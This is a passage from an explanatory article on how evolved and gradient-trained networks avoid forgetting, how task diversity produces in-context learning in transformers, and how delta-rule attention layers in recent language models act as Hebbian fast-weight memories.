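This is strong evidence that a small network can avoid forgetting if each task changes a different set of weights. It doesn't show that evolution can discover this arrangement, because Velez and Clune placed the two sources by hand and connected each to one season, which effectively gave the learning rule information about the current season. When they let evolution place and connect the sources in preliminary experiments, the sources often ended up too close together or had stray inputs.

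### Old skills that survive in a population

If a network's weights stay fixed during its life, old skills can survive only in the genomes that selection keeps. *Lifelong Evolution of Swarms* (Leuzzi, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a simulated swarm of five robots, each controlled by a copy of the same network. The robots searched a 5-metre square arena for boxes of a target colour and carried them to a drop zone. Picking up a target box earned 1 point, delivering it earned 2, and picking up any other box lost 1. NEAT evolved a population of 300 controllers for 200 generations with red as the target, then 200 with green, then 200 with red again.

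The best controller scored 24.54 on red before the first change. After 200 generations of selection for green, the scores were:

| | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Best green controller | 32.36 | 2.08 |
| Whichever member is best at each colour | 32.36 | 14.64 |
| Best controller, with a penalty for genetic change | 21.44 | 15.38 |
| Best controller, with the penalty tuned to each run | 28.5 | 19.52 |

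The best controller for the green target had lost nearly all its skill with red boxes, but another member of the population still had more than half of the original score. When red became the target again, the population returned to its old score within 50 generations, compared with about 200 the first time. Evolution automatically tests the whole population on the old task when that task returns, but an engineer who needs one controller for a real swarm would have to run that test separately to benefit from this variety.

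The penalty in the last two rows makes the best individual keep its old skills. Leuzzi and colleagues lowered each controller's score by its genetic distance from the best red controller, multiplied by a constant, λ. They adapted this from elastic weight consolidation, a gradient-training method that penalises changes to weights that were important for an earlier task. Early (2019), in *Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting When Evolving Neural Networks*, had already adapted the same method for evolution, reasoning that many weight settings solve any given task, so two tasks probably share some solutions.

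With the same λ in all runs, remembering red lowered the score on green by about a third. Tuning λ separately for each run reduced this loss, but with only five runs, the last row is probably optimistic. The penalty also left the population with one or very few of the distinct groups that NEAT tries to preserve, which could make it harder to adapt to later changes.

### Twenty tasks and a million weights

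These experiments did not compare evolution with reinforcement learning, the usual way of training such controllers, in which a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Nisioti and others made that comparison in an earlier study from 2025, using series of related tasks. They reported that reinforcement learning often collapsed when the task changed, while evolved networks progressed to harder tasks. However, they measured only how well the networks learned new tasks, not whether the networks forgot old ones.

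Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*. They compared an evolution strategy and a genetic algorithm with PPO, three versions of PPO designed for changing tasks, and a version that trains a population. All methods trained the same networks for the same number of simulated time steps. Each network's weights stayed fixed while it acted, and the methods received no signal when the task changed.

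| Environment | Weights and biases | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar: drive a weak car up a hill | 371 | sensor readings, gravity or order of actions |
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 386 | sensor readings, pole length or order of actions |
| Acrobot: swing up a two-part pendulum | 435 | sensor readings, weight of the parts or order of actions |
| MiniGrid: find a goal in an empty room | 7,758 | size of the room |
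| HalfCheetah: make a two-legged robot run | 19,590 | sensor readings, friction or direction of actions |
| Kinetix: solve physics puzzles from an image | 1,128,256 | the whole puzzle |

There were 18 combinations of environment and change, and every run had twenty tasks in sequence. In 13 combinations, two tasks alternated. In four, the network's sensor readings changed in ten different ways, each used twice. In the remaining one, Kinetix, all twenty tasks were different.

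Nisioti and colleagues measured learning as the score on each task at the end of training on it, and forgetting as how much of that score the network later lost. When two tasks alternated, they measured the loss after one period of training on the other task; in longer sequences, they measured it at the end of the run. They defined the balance between the two as learning minus forgetting, which equals the network's remaining score on the old task. A network that reaches 0.9 on a task and later falls to 0.6 has forgotten 0.3, so its balance is 0.6. A method that masters every new task but loses it at once has a balance of zero, even if it can relearn the task in a few generations.

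By this measure, ES had the best balance in eight of the 18 combinations, significantly better than every gradient method. No gradient method was significantly better than both evolutionary methods in any combination. The GA learned new tasks best in ten combinations, but it forgot more than ES in all ten. It forgot less than all the gradient methods in six combinations and more than all of them in five, including Kinetix.

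ES also tended to score highest on the next task before any training on it, doing so in 10 of the 14 combinations for which Nisioti and colleagues reported this score. No method could solve a Kinetix puzzle it had not trained on.

When a single network could handle both tasks, ES often found one and kept it. Such a network is a fixed compromise, like the forager that eats everything, although some lost little or no performance. The GA was more like a population in which red-eaters and blue-eaters replace each other after every swap.

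### When two tasks share a solution

A network with a single weight might solve task A with any value from 0 to 3 and task B with any value from 2 to 5, so values from 2 to 3 solve both. If an ES with σ = 0.1 has its centre at 1.9 when the task changes from A to B, about 16% of the perturbed copies have weights above 2. These copies score higher than the rest, so the ES moves its centre upwards until it reaches about 2.3 or 2.4, where practically every copy solves B. When task A returns, every copy solves that too, so there are no differences in score to move the centre.

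A GA is more likely to leave the shared region. All weights between 2 and 5 are equally good for task B, so the population can drift anywhere in that range. If its average drifts to 3.5, the average network no longer solves A. The spread of weights across the population can also help the GA when a new task arrives, since some member may already solve it.

ES can also get stuck. If its centre had been at 1.4 when task B arrived, the nearest solution would have been six standard deviations away. All its copies would have failed equally, so ES would have had no difference in score to guide its next move. Something similar happened when Nisioti and colleagues reversed the order of the actions in Acrobot and MountainCar. The scores of the perturbed copies hardly differed after the change, and ES stayed with the first order it had learned. Only the GA fully learned both orders in both environments,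 but it forgot one every time it learned the other.

To measure the region of solutions around a real network, Nisioti and colleagues added random noise to its weights, scaled to the size of each layer's weights. They defined the region's width as the amount of noise at which half of the altered copies no longer solved the task. In the classic control and MiniGrid combinations, the median width for ES was 3.9 times PPO's. For the GA, it was 2.3 times PPO's, with large differences between environments. The ES result fits earlier findings that ES tends to find wide regions because it optimizes the average score of many altered copies.

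They then counted how many copies solved both the current task and the next one after noise equal to 10% of each layer's size was added. The share of copies that did so had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the balance between learning and forgetting, where 1 would mean that cases ranked in the same order on both measures. The relationship also held within individual combinations, so differences in difficulty between pairs of tasks cannot fully explain it.

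The correlation is less impressive because the two measures partly overlap. If a network solves both tasks and small changes don't break it, many of its altered copies will also solve both. The same network will score well on the old task, which is what the balance measures. It would be better to test whether a gradient method forgets less when the regions it finds are widened. Nisioti and colleagues suggest adding noise to PPO's weights during training, which could widen them.

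Some support comes from an artificial problem with two weights, where the overlap between tasks could be set directly. Two tasks shared a region 0.1 wide in which all solutions were equally good. With σ = 0.05, ES stayed in the region, but the GA ended there in only 1 of 24 runs. Reducing the GA's mutations to σ = 0.01 kept it there in 21 runs. ES left the region when its perturbations were at least as large as the region. So the advantage depends on the size of the perturbations relative to the overlap, and ES does not automatically preserve old skills.

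The evidence is also weaker for larger networks. Nisioti and colleagues measured the overlap only in networks with up to 7,758 weights. In Kinetix, the solutions that ES found were about as sensitive to noise as PPO's, and the GA's were more sensitive. Both evolutionary methods still learned the Kinetix puzzles better than the gradient methods, but wide regions can't explain that. (Whether ES also forgets less when it tunes language models is disputed.)

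### Why gradient-trained networks stop learning

Besides forgetting, PPO sometimes remained stuck on its first solution because it had lost the capacity to keep learning. A gradient-trained network that has gone through many tasks often learns the next one less well than a new network would. This can happen even when the network still remembers old tasks.

Researchers have proposed several causes, and each of the three special versions of PPO targets one of them:

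| Method | Suspected cause | Remedy | Learned tasks better than PPO in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDo | neurons that have fallen silent | reset them regularly | 10 of 18 |
| TRAC | weights that have moved far from their starting values | pull them back | 8 of 18 |
| C-CHAIN | training on some inputs changes the response to others | penalise these side effects | 15 of 18 |

Each of these methods forgot more than PPO in over half of the combinations, partly because a network that learns more has more to forget.

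Silent neurons, usually called dormant neurons, are the easiest cause to picture. Many networks use neurons that output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose such a neuron has one input, always between 0 and 1, with a weight of 1, and it adds a constant of −2. The total never rises above −1, so the neuron always outputs zero. A small change to the weight or the constant doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent changes neither. Mutation can still change both. If it adds normal noise with σ = 0.5 to each, the neuron will be able to respond again in about 8% of offspring.

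Nisioti and colleagues counted a neuron as dormant if its average activity was at most 2.5% of the average for its layer. On CartPole with reversed actions, PPO's share of dormant neurons rose from 14% after the first task to 50%, or about 16 of the 32 hidden neurons, after the twentieth. The share for both evolutionary methods averaged 24% and did not rise as the tasks changed. Changing the task is therefore not enough by itself to make dormant neurons accumulate, and Nisioti and colleagues suggest that gradient training may be necessary.

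But dormant neurons can't be the whole reason that PPO stops learning. On MountainCar with reversed actions, PPO became stuck on one order of the actions with 38% of its neurons dormant. In untrained networks, which can still learn the task, the share was 49%. Nisioti and colleagues also note a wider dispute about whether dormant neurons and other signs cause the problem or are only symptoms of it. In HalfCheetah and Kinetix, where the networks use a different type of neuron, almost none were dormant under any method.

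In the classic control tasks and Kinetix, the GA kept learning even though its weights grew to between ten and a hundred times their original scale, or more. Weights this large can make PPO's gradient vanish, because the network becomes almost certain which action to choose and small changes to the weights no longer affect that choice. The GA's mutations can still change which action the network chooses.

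### How fair was the comparison?

Evolution used far more experience than PPO usually needed. In the classic control tasks, each generation tested 512 networks in three episodes each, and a task lasted 200 generations. Training a network with about 400 weights on one task therefore took 307,200 episodes, or up to 154 million time steps. PPO received the same number of time steps, but when the task did not change, it generally solved the classic control tasks within the equivalent of a few dozen generations.

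The equal budget may therefore have hurt PPO. PPO made 480,000 gradient steps on each classic control task, many of them after it had already learned the task. Nisioti and colleagues found that it did much better with one eighth as many updates. On Acrobot with ten changes of sensor readings, its learning score rose from 0.44 to 1.00, and the score it kept after training on the next task rose from 0.29 to 0.76. This also explains why population-based PPO had the best balance among the gradient methods in eight combinations. It divided the training among eight networks, so each received an eighth of the updates, and the networks soon became nearly identical.

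Giving PPO fewer updates did not always remove ES's advantage. When CartPole alternated between normal and reversed actions, PPO with fewer updates kept nothing of the old task, while ES kept 0.46. When the change was a longer pole instead, PPO kept about two thirds and ES kept everything. Nisioti and colleagues also tested the classic control tasks with each task lasting 50 or 400 generations instead of 200. In every case, there was an evolutionary method that no gradient method matched on both learning and retention.

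Gradient training beat evolution most clearly in HalfCheetah. Gradient methods reached higher scores even when the task never changed, so their advantage did not come from coping better with change. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that running well requires finely tuned weights, which gradient steps can find but ES tends to smooth over. Evolution may also have done worse because it had only 16 generations per task, compared with 200 in the other environments.

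Nisioti and colleagues were also inconsistent about which methods could adjust their own settings. One version of population-based PPO adjusted its own learning rate and kept more of its old skill on HalfCheetah than ES did. They left it out of the main comparison because the other gradient methods could not adjust their settings during a run. But on MountainCar and Kinetix, they used a GA that adjusted the size of its own mutations.

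They added that adjustment because of how they scored populations. Researchers usually report the score of a GA's best member, but Nisioti and colleagues tested a single network whose weights were the average of all members' weights. This avoids picking a member that scored well only by luck in a noisy test. But if some members solve a task with a weight near 1 and others with a weight near 5, a network with the average weight of 3 may not solve it. In half the runs on MountainCar with no changes, the ordinary GA's average network never reached the goal, although its best member did.

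Scoring the average network also hides what a varied population can do. Nisioti and colleagues added novelty search to the GA and tested it on DeepSea, where only one sequence of twelve actions earns a reward and that sequence changes with each task. The best member found the new sequence after 57% of changes, compared with 11% for the ordinary GA. On most of the other tasks, novelty search made the average network worse or no better, because the members had become too different to average. Scores for the average network would also miss old skills that only a few members retain, like those in the swarm. A population that keeps evolving can use those skills when an old task returns, but an engineer who deploys one network loses them.

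## Do large models learn to learn because their training tasks vary?

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can adapt while their weights stay fixed, as some recurrent networks do. A user can invent a word and define it, and the model will then use it correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model learns from its context, the text it has received so far. In-weights learning is the slower process of storing knowledge in the weights during training.

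The forager example suggests why such an ability might appear. A coin toss at each birth decided the role of each food, so learning was useful. In a large model, gradient descent takes the place of evolution, the trained weights correspond to the genome, and one stretch of text corresponds to a lifetime. By the same reasoning, training on many different tasks should produce a model that can learn, much as Chalmers's evolutionary search did once it evolved learning rules on about ten tasks instead of one.

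### From recurrent agents to language models

In 2016, two groups used gradient training as the outer loop for agents that learn from rewards. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on many related tasks and gave it the reward as an input. After training, the network's activity carried out a reinforcement-learning procedure that could explore differently, and learn at a different speed, from the algorithm that had set the weights. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues likewise trained a network whose weights held a learning algorithm and whose activity held its progress on the current task. On new decision problems, this network performed nearly as well as hand-designed algorithms with mathematical guarantees. Lange and Sprekeler's bandit networks learned in the same way.

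These researchers chose tasks that forced their agents to learn, but nobody did this for language models. Developers train those models to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. Most are transformers, networks that read a sequence and use a process called attention to let each position draw information from earlier ones. In 2020, the language model GPT-3 turned out to learn from examples in its input, although its developers had designed neither the network nor its training objective for this purpose.

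### Which properties of the data matter?

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause of in-context learning in the training data. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence showed the network eight labelled drawings, then a ninth that it had to label. The network was a transformer with 12 layers that represented each item by 64 numbers.

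Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels. In some sequences, called bursty, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could copy its label from there. To see which method a network used, Chan and colleagues showed it new characters labelled 0 or 1 at random. Only a network that used the context could get more than half right.

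In-context learning grew stronger as the share of bursty sequences rose, and as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and then, with rotated and reflected copies, to 12,800. It also grew stronger when each character had several possible labels but kept the same one throughout a sequence. This last condition is closest to assigning foods their roles at a forager's birth. Most changes that strengthened in-context learning weakened the network's memory for the trained labels.

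The two abilities could coexist when a few characters were common and most were rare. Chan and colleagues made the frequency of the nth most common character proportional to 1/n, which is roughly the pattern of word frequencies in natural languages. With 12,800 characters, the ten most common make up about 29% of the data. The network memorised these ten and still learned new characters from context.

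Recurrent networks with the same number of layers and weights never learned from context in this task, which seems odd after the successes of 2016. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, attribute this to memory. A transformer keeps separate activity for every item in its context, while a recurrent network has to fit everything it has learned into a fixed number of activities. When they compared several types of network, the size of this memory was a much better predictor of how well the networks learned than the number of weights. Playing a bandit requires remembering far less than telling apart eight drawings.

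### How many tasks are enough?

Kirsch and colleagues created tasks from a standard set of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the images with a random linear transformation and shuffled the ten labels. They then trained transformers on different numbers of tasks. With few tasks, the network memorised them all and did not improve when given examples. With more, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given. With at least 8,192 (2¹³), it learned tasks it had not been trained on.

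This ability extended beyond digits. Given 99 labelled pictures of clothing, a network trained only on digit tasks classified the hundredth correctly 62% of the time, while ordinary gradient descent on the same kind of data scored 51%. On small colour photographs, the network scored only 19%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Training often stalled at first. In one case the error barely fell for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply, much like the foraging experiment in which fitness stagnated for 1,000 generations. The stall disappeared when part of each batch used the same arrangement of labels every time. The network could memorise that part first, and general learning followed.

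Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured the transition in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using linear regression problems with known best solutions. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network saw up to 16 examples, each pairing an input x, also a list of eight numbers, with an output y equal to w·x plus noise. It had to predict the output for the next input. Training drew on a fixed set of M tasks. The main network trained on 128 million sequences of examples, or almost 8,000 per task when M was 2¹⁴.

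More training on the same tasks made the network worse at new tasks when M was below a threshold, but better at them when M was above it.

| Task | Transformer | Training tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kirsch and colleagues: scrambled digits | various sizes | at least 8,192 |
| Raventós and colleagues: regression | 4 layers, 64 numbers per item | between 2,048 and 4,096 |
| Raventós and colleagues: regression | 8 layers, 128 numbers per item | between 16,384 and 32,768 |

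The threshold therefore varies with the setup. Among small networks, it rose with network size, and it fell when training penalised large weights. It also roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled between 8 and 32.

Later theory supports the idea of a threshold. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024), Lu and colleagues analysed a simplified form of attention and found a transition from memorising to generalising as tasks became more diverse. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the transition remains when the training tasks are structured, regardless of which tasks the test uses.

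### Why don't the networks simply memorise?

A version of the regression task with only one dimension shows what the networks are choosing between. Each task is now a slope w, and y = wx plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. Suppose training used only two slopes, 1 and −1. The best strategy for those tasks is to average the known slopes, giving each one a weight

pᵢ ∝ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the total squared error that slope i would make on the examples. A general learner would instead estimate the slope from scratch, using a method called ridge regression:

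ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Suppose a new task has a slope of 0.3, and the network gets four examples with x = 1 and an average y of 0.3. The memoriser puts almost all its weight on the slope of 1, so its estimate is 1. The general learner's estimate is 1.2/4.25, or about 0.28. But if the true slope is 1 and the examples average 1, the memoriser's estimate of 1 is correct, while the general learner's is 0.94.

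For any finite set of training tasks, memorising them gives the lowest average training error. Even 32,768 tasks leave large gaps in eight dimensions, because a grid of that many points would have fewer than four values per dimension. Yet above the threshold, Raventós and colleagues' transformers behaved like the general learner, although this gave them a higher training error than memorising would have.

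The parallel with the forager is therefore inexact. Foragers evolve to learn because they would get less food with a fixed taste, but these transformers would have scored better by memorising. Task variety seems to have worked by slowing memorisation, not by making it a worse solution. The parallel is exact only if every task is new, because general learning is then the best solution for transformers too.

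*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) supports this reading with a small transformer. It attributes the threshold to how fast the memorising and generalising parts of the network develop, not to limited memory capacity. Its theory also explains why networks near the threshold split into two kinds, as Lange and Sprekeler's did near the bandit boundary.

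*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) describes general learning as a rough approximation to memorising. In the example, slopes of 1 and −1 have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A network that had learned only this mean and variance, and treated slopes as normally distributed, would use exactly the ridge formula above. It would become a memoriser only when it had also learned that no other slopes occur. On this account, a network can learn to generalise before it memorises, even if nothing in its training objective rewards generalisation.

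### In-context learning that fades

If memorising is merely slow, it should eventually replace in-context learning when training runs for longer. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that it often does. Chan and colleagues had stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment for up to 50 million steps, with 1,600 characters and a copy of the answer in every context. In-context learning peaked and then faded as memory for the labels slowly improved. The training error kept falling, so an engineer who watched only that number would have missed the decline.

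Deeper networks lost the ability at about the same rate. Training on more characters, or on a moderately uneven mix of common and rare ones, delayed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. Each setting was run only twice, but the ability also faded when the researchers replaced the drawings with word representations from a language model.

The fading resembles the Baldwin effect. The labels never changed, so the network could gradually build in answers it had once looked up. But Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that the network did not fully build in the answers. They traced the change in a two-layer transformer trained on 12,800 characters, with two labelled examples in each context.

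Initially, the network's first layer linked each drawing to the label that followed it, and the second layer found the drawing that matched the query and copied its label. Later, the first layer stopped linking drawings to labels. The second layer instead copied from the context the label it had memorised for the query's character, even if that label was now paired with a different drawing. When the correct label was missing from the context, the network performed close to chance.

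The two strategies shared the copying mechanism, and the slow growth of the second helped the first to appear. Singh and colleagues also made in-context learning last by making the query the same drawing as one in the context, instead of another drawing of the same character. Switching strategies then had no long-term advantage.

Researchers disagree about whether enough variety can prevent fading altogether. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network four times longer and saw no sign of fading above the threshold. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks above the threshold in their regression experiments moved closer to the general solution and also kept moving closer to the memorising one. They expect that memorising would eventually dominate at every level of diversity they tested.

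*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) instead proposes a true limit, K*, above which a network never memorises its tasks however long it trains. In its set-up, the limit was about 7,000 tasks. Below it, the time a network took to memorise grew roughly as 1/(K* − K)², where K is the number of tasks, so going from 6,000 tasks to 6,900 would make memorising take 100 times as long. A finite experiment cannot easily distinguish a delay of that size from an infinite one. The difference may not matter to an engineer, who has to stop training at some point, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about training much longer on the same tasks.

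### Varied tasks and changing tasks

In the experiments so far, the tasks came in random order. Training on 10,000 shuffled tasks provides great variety, but the mixture stays the same throughout training, so the task distribution is stationary for the outer loop. This is like a forager whose foods get their roles by a coin toss at each birth, rather than one whose foods swap roles every thousand generations.

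Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, trained a four-layer transformer for 50,000 steps on a task that drifted during training. They varied how long a task lasted and how reliable the examples in the context were, then gave the network contexts that contradicted the current task. A preference score of 1 meant that the network followed the context, and 0 meant that it followed its weights.

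The results largely matched the predictions of evolutionary theory. Networks relied on their weights when the task was stable, and on the context when the task was volatile and the examples were reliable. This agrees with the forager table and with the fruit-fly experiments, in which the reliability of experience also mattered. But the results don't yet show that the timing of the changes caused the networks to rely on one or the other.

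In one experiment, the network had to predict points on a wave with a certain height and horizontal shift. These two numbers, θ, changed at each training step t:

θₜ = αθₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θ̃ₜ

θ̃ₜ is a fresh random draw, and α sets the stability. However, averaging old values with new draws also narrows the range of waves. At α = 0.8, the long-run standard deviation of θ is only a third of its value at α = 0. More stable training therefore also had less varied tasks, and a fixed average wave was a better answer. Shuffling the same waves might have given a similar result.

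The other experiment separates the two better. Each of the 1,623 Omniglot characters had a label of 0 or 1 that sometimes flipped. However often it flipped, each label was 0 about half the time in the long run, so only the timing differed. At a stability of 0.95, a label lasted about 40 training steps on average. If all characters came up equally often, the network classified each one only about three times before its label changed, which left little time to store the label in the weights. Below a stability of 0.95, the preference for context depended mainly on how reliable the context was. As labels became permanent, that preference fell sharply unless the context was perfectly reliable.

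That exception may have arisen because training stopped too early. Ku and colleagues suggest instead that using context may have almost no downside for a transformer, or that memorising is too hard to learn. But their networks were trained on 6.4 million sequences, while the two-layer network of Singh and colleagues finished switching away from in-context learning only after about 20 million.

Ku and colleagues' label experiment is therefore the best evidence that the timing of change affects whether a transformer relies on learning or memory. The evidence is limited because the clearest drop came near complete stability, where a single set of labels replaced many. Training a second network on the same sequences in random order would isolate the effect of timing.

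Order can matter in other ways. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports that showing a network the same examples in a fixed order, instead of reshuffling them, changes what it learns, though it does not study in-context learning. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) used contexts containing two subtasks followed by a task that combined them, and varied the number of examples of each. With ten examples of each subtask and four of the combination, the network learned the subtasks first and used them for the combination. With four of each subtask and 16 of the combination, it learned to solve the combination directly. Both results show that the arrangement of examples can affect the solution a network learns, but neither shows that producing a learner requires a changing outer loop.

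A task can also change within one context, much as the food can be swapped halfway through a forager's life. Most theory of in-context learning assumes that the task stays fixed, according to *Learning to Adapt* (Qin, Jiang and Zhu, 2026). The paper analyzes regression problems whose answer drifts as the examples arrive, and finds advantages for gated attention, which can control how much earlier examples count.

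### Text was not written as a set of tasks

The researchers could easily count the tasks in these experiments because they generated them. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide ordinary text into tasks or measure their diversity. A developer therefore cannot use a threshold of 16,384 regression problems to work out how much text a language model needs.

Text does share some of the properties that mattered in Chan and colleagues' experiments. Suppose a minor character called Ilse appears 50 times in one novel and nowhere else. A model that memorised facts about her would rarely use them again, but one that could infer who she was from the first chapters would predict the later chapters better. Common words, by contrast, have fairly stable meanings, so it is useful to store them in the weights. Chan and colleagues place natural text between ordinary training data,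 where labels stay the same, and the designed tasks that force a network to learn anew each time.

This is a plausible explanation of why language models learn in context, but the controlled evidence comes from much smaller networks trained on artificial sequences. The explanation also suggests why the ability has not faded away in large language models. Text contains many rare names and words, and training usually ends long before each has appeared often enough for the model to memorise it.

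### Do deployed models learn?

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. Children choose what to pay attention to, switch between watching and trying things out, and notice when they are doing badly. Engineers do all of this for an AI model beforehand, by selecting the data, arranging the stages of training and checking the results. If the world then changes, they have to build a new model or retrain the old one. Collecting more data in advance doesn't solve the problem, because real life keeps producing cases that no training set contains.

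Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that users can adapt a model by giving it instructions and examples, but they count this as the user's work. They also discuss recent methods that let a model adapt while running, some of which update its weights. They call these methods minor variations on a rigid system compared with a child learning a whole language.

Dupoux and colleagues propose a remedy close to neuroevolution. An outer loop would evolve an agent's starting state and a fixed controller that decides when and how the agent learns. The environments would gradually become more diverse and unpredictable. The experiments on task variety support the emphasis on diversity, and the stalled training in Kirsch and colleagues' work gives some reason to begin with easier environments. But the plan has no results yet, and it would need an enormous amount of computation. Each simulated life gives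 the outer loop only one data point, and Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of lives with millions of data points each, or at least a trillion data points in total.

The best reply comes from work older than their paper. Kirsch and colleagues define a learning algorithm as a procedure whose predictions improve as it receives more data. By this definition, a transformer trained only on digits is learning if it gets better at recognising clothing with each example. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) found that released language models similarly learned new associations from repetition in their context and reached 90 to 100% accuracy, although two of the models then got worse with further repetition. Stanley and colleagues had already shown with robots in 2003 that a network can learn while its weights stay fixed. Such a network can also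 choose its own data, as did the agents that Duan and colleagues trained, which had to explore in order to learn.

"Essentially nothing" is therefore too strong, but the reply answers only part of the criticism. A model's in-context learning disappears when the context ends, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares to long-term memory loss. Evolution has a similar limit, since offspring don't inherit what their parents learned, but an animal's lifetime lasts much longer than a model's context. A transformer can't easily match it with a longer context, because the computation for standard attention grows with the square of the context's length, so a context ten times as long needs about 100 times as much computation.

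The disagreement is thus mostly about whether learning has to last. One could test for lasting learning by giving a deployed model the same unfamiliar job in 100 separate contexts, without help from engineers or notes from earlier attempts, and checking whether it improved from one context to the next. In-context learning alone could not produce such improvement, however varied the training tasks had been, because every context would start from the same weights.

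## Have evolved plasticity and evolutionary search worked at scale?

Some language models now update a small set of weights with every word they read, and researchers have used evolutionary search to tune models with billions of weights. So far these are separate achievements. People designed the update rules for the first group of models, and gradient descent trained the rest of each model. The evolutionary searches tuned weights for tasks that did not change.

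### Plastic networks trained by gradient descent

Najarro and Risi's evolution strategy had to score whole lifetimes to find its plasticity coefficients. Gradient descent can set them instead. A Hebbian update uses only multiplication and addition, so a program can calculate how each coefficient affects the error at the end of a lifetime.

Miconi, Clune and Stanley did it in *Differentiable plasticity* (2018). Each connection in their networks had a fixed part, w, and a plastic part, H:

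effective weight = w + αH

H ← (1 − η)H + ηxy

H starts each lifetime at zero and then follows a running average of the product of the two neurons' activities, x and y. Gradient descent set w, α and η over many lifetimes. A connection with α = 0 never changes, and one with a large α depends mostly on experience. Networks with more than two million trained parameters learned to memorise new photographs and then reconstruct them, which ordinary recurrent networks failed to do.

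In *Backpropamine* (2019), Miconi, Rawal and colleagues let a network control its own plasticity through a neuromodulatory signal that it computed. LSTMs with millions of weights predicted text slightly better with this addition than ordinary LSTMs of the same size.

### A Hebbian memory inside language models

In standard attention, a transformer stores two lists of numbers for every earlier position in the text. The key is for finding the position again, and the value is the content to retrieve. This store grows with the text. Linear attention replaces it with a matrix S of fixed size. At position t, the model computes a key k, a value v and a query q from the current word, then updates the matrix and reads from it:

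Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

output = Sₜqₜ

The term vₜkₜᵀ is an outer product, a table of the products of each number in the value with each number in the key. If we treat S as the weights of a small network that turns keys into values, each weight changes by the product of the activities at its two ends, which is the plain Hebbian rule. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber pointed this out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) and traced the idea to networks of the early 1990s.

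Because this rule only adds, it cannot replace an outdated value. Schlag and colleagues proposed the delta rule instead:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The memory currently returns the value Sₜ₋₁kₜ for this key, so the rule adds only the error. The model computes the learning rate βₜ, usually between 0 and 1, from the current word. Apart from the notation, this is the error-correcting rule that evolved in Giannakakis and colleagues' prediction task.

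For example, let the key for red food be (1, 0) and the key for blue food be (0, 1). The value is 1 for nourishing food and −1 for poison, so S is a single row of two numbers. With β = 1, the two rules give:

| What the text reports | S with linear attention | S with the delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| Red is nourishing | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Red is nourishing | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Red is now poison | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

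After the swap, the delta rule returns −1 for red, but linear attention still returns 1, much as the animal in the T-maze kept turning left after a long run of success.

The delta rule can still overwrite useful memories when keys overlap. Suppose S is (1, 0) and the next fact to store is that purple food, with the key (0.6, 0.8), is poison. S returns 0.6 for purple instead of −1, so the error is −1.6 and S becomes (0.04, −1.28). It now gives the right answer for purple, but its answer for red has fallen from 1 to 0.04. A matrix can hold only as many completely separate keys as it has columns, which is one reason developers usually keep some layers of standard attention.

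### How large are these models?

Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* (2025) describes a language model with 48 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for each word. Three of every four attention layers use a delta rule that also lets old memories fade at separately controlled rates. Moonshot trained this model and a version with standard attention in every layer on the same 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, Kimi Linear scored 51.0 and the standard version scored 47.2. On a test of retrieval from long texts, they scored 84.3 and 81.3. Kimi Linear also used up to 75% less memory for earlier text and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

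Alibaba uses a similar mixture of layers in Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-weight model released in 2025, and in a 397-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model released in February 2026. Alibaba also changed several other things in these models, so their overall scores don't show how much the delta rule contributed.

A smaller comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of error correction. In *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh trained models with 1.3 billion weights. Their gated delta rule averaged about 55.3% on common-sense questions, against 54.9% for Mamba2, whose memory fades but has no error correction. Correcting errors therefore seems to help only slightly on ordinary questions. The large savings in Kimi Linear come mainly from its fixed-size memory, which simpler rules also provide.

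### Layers that train themselves while reading

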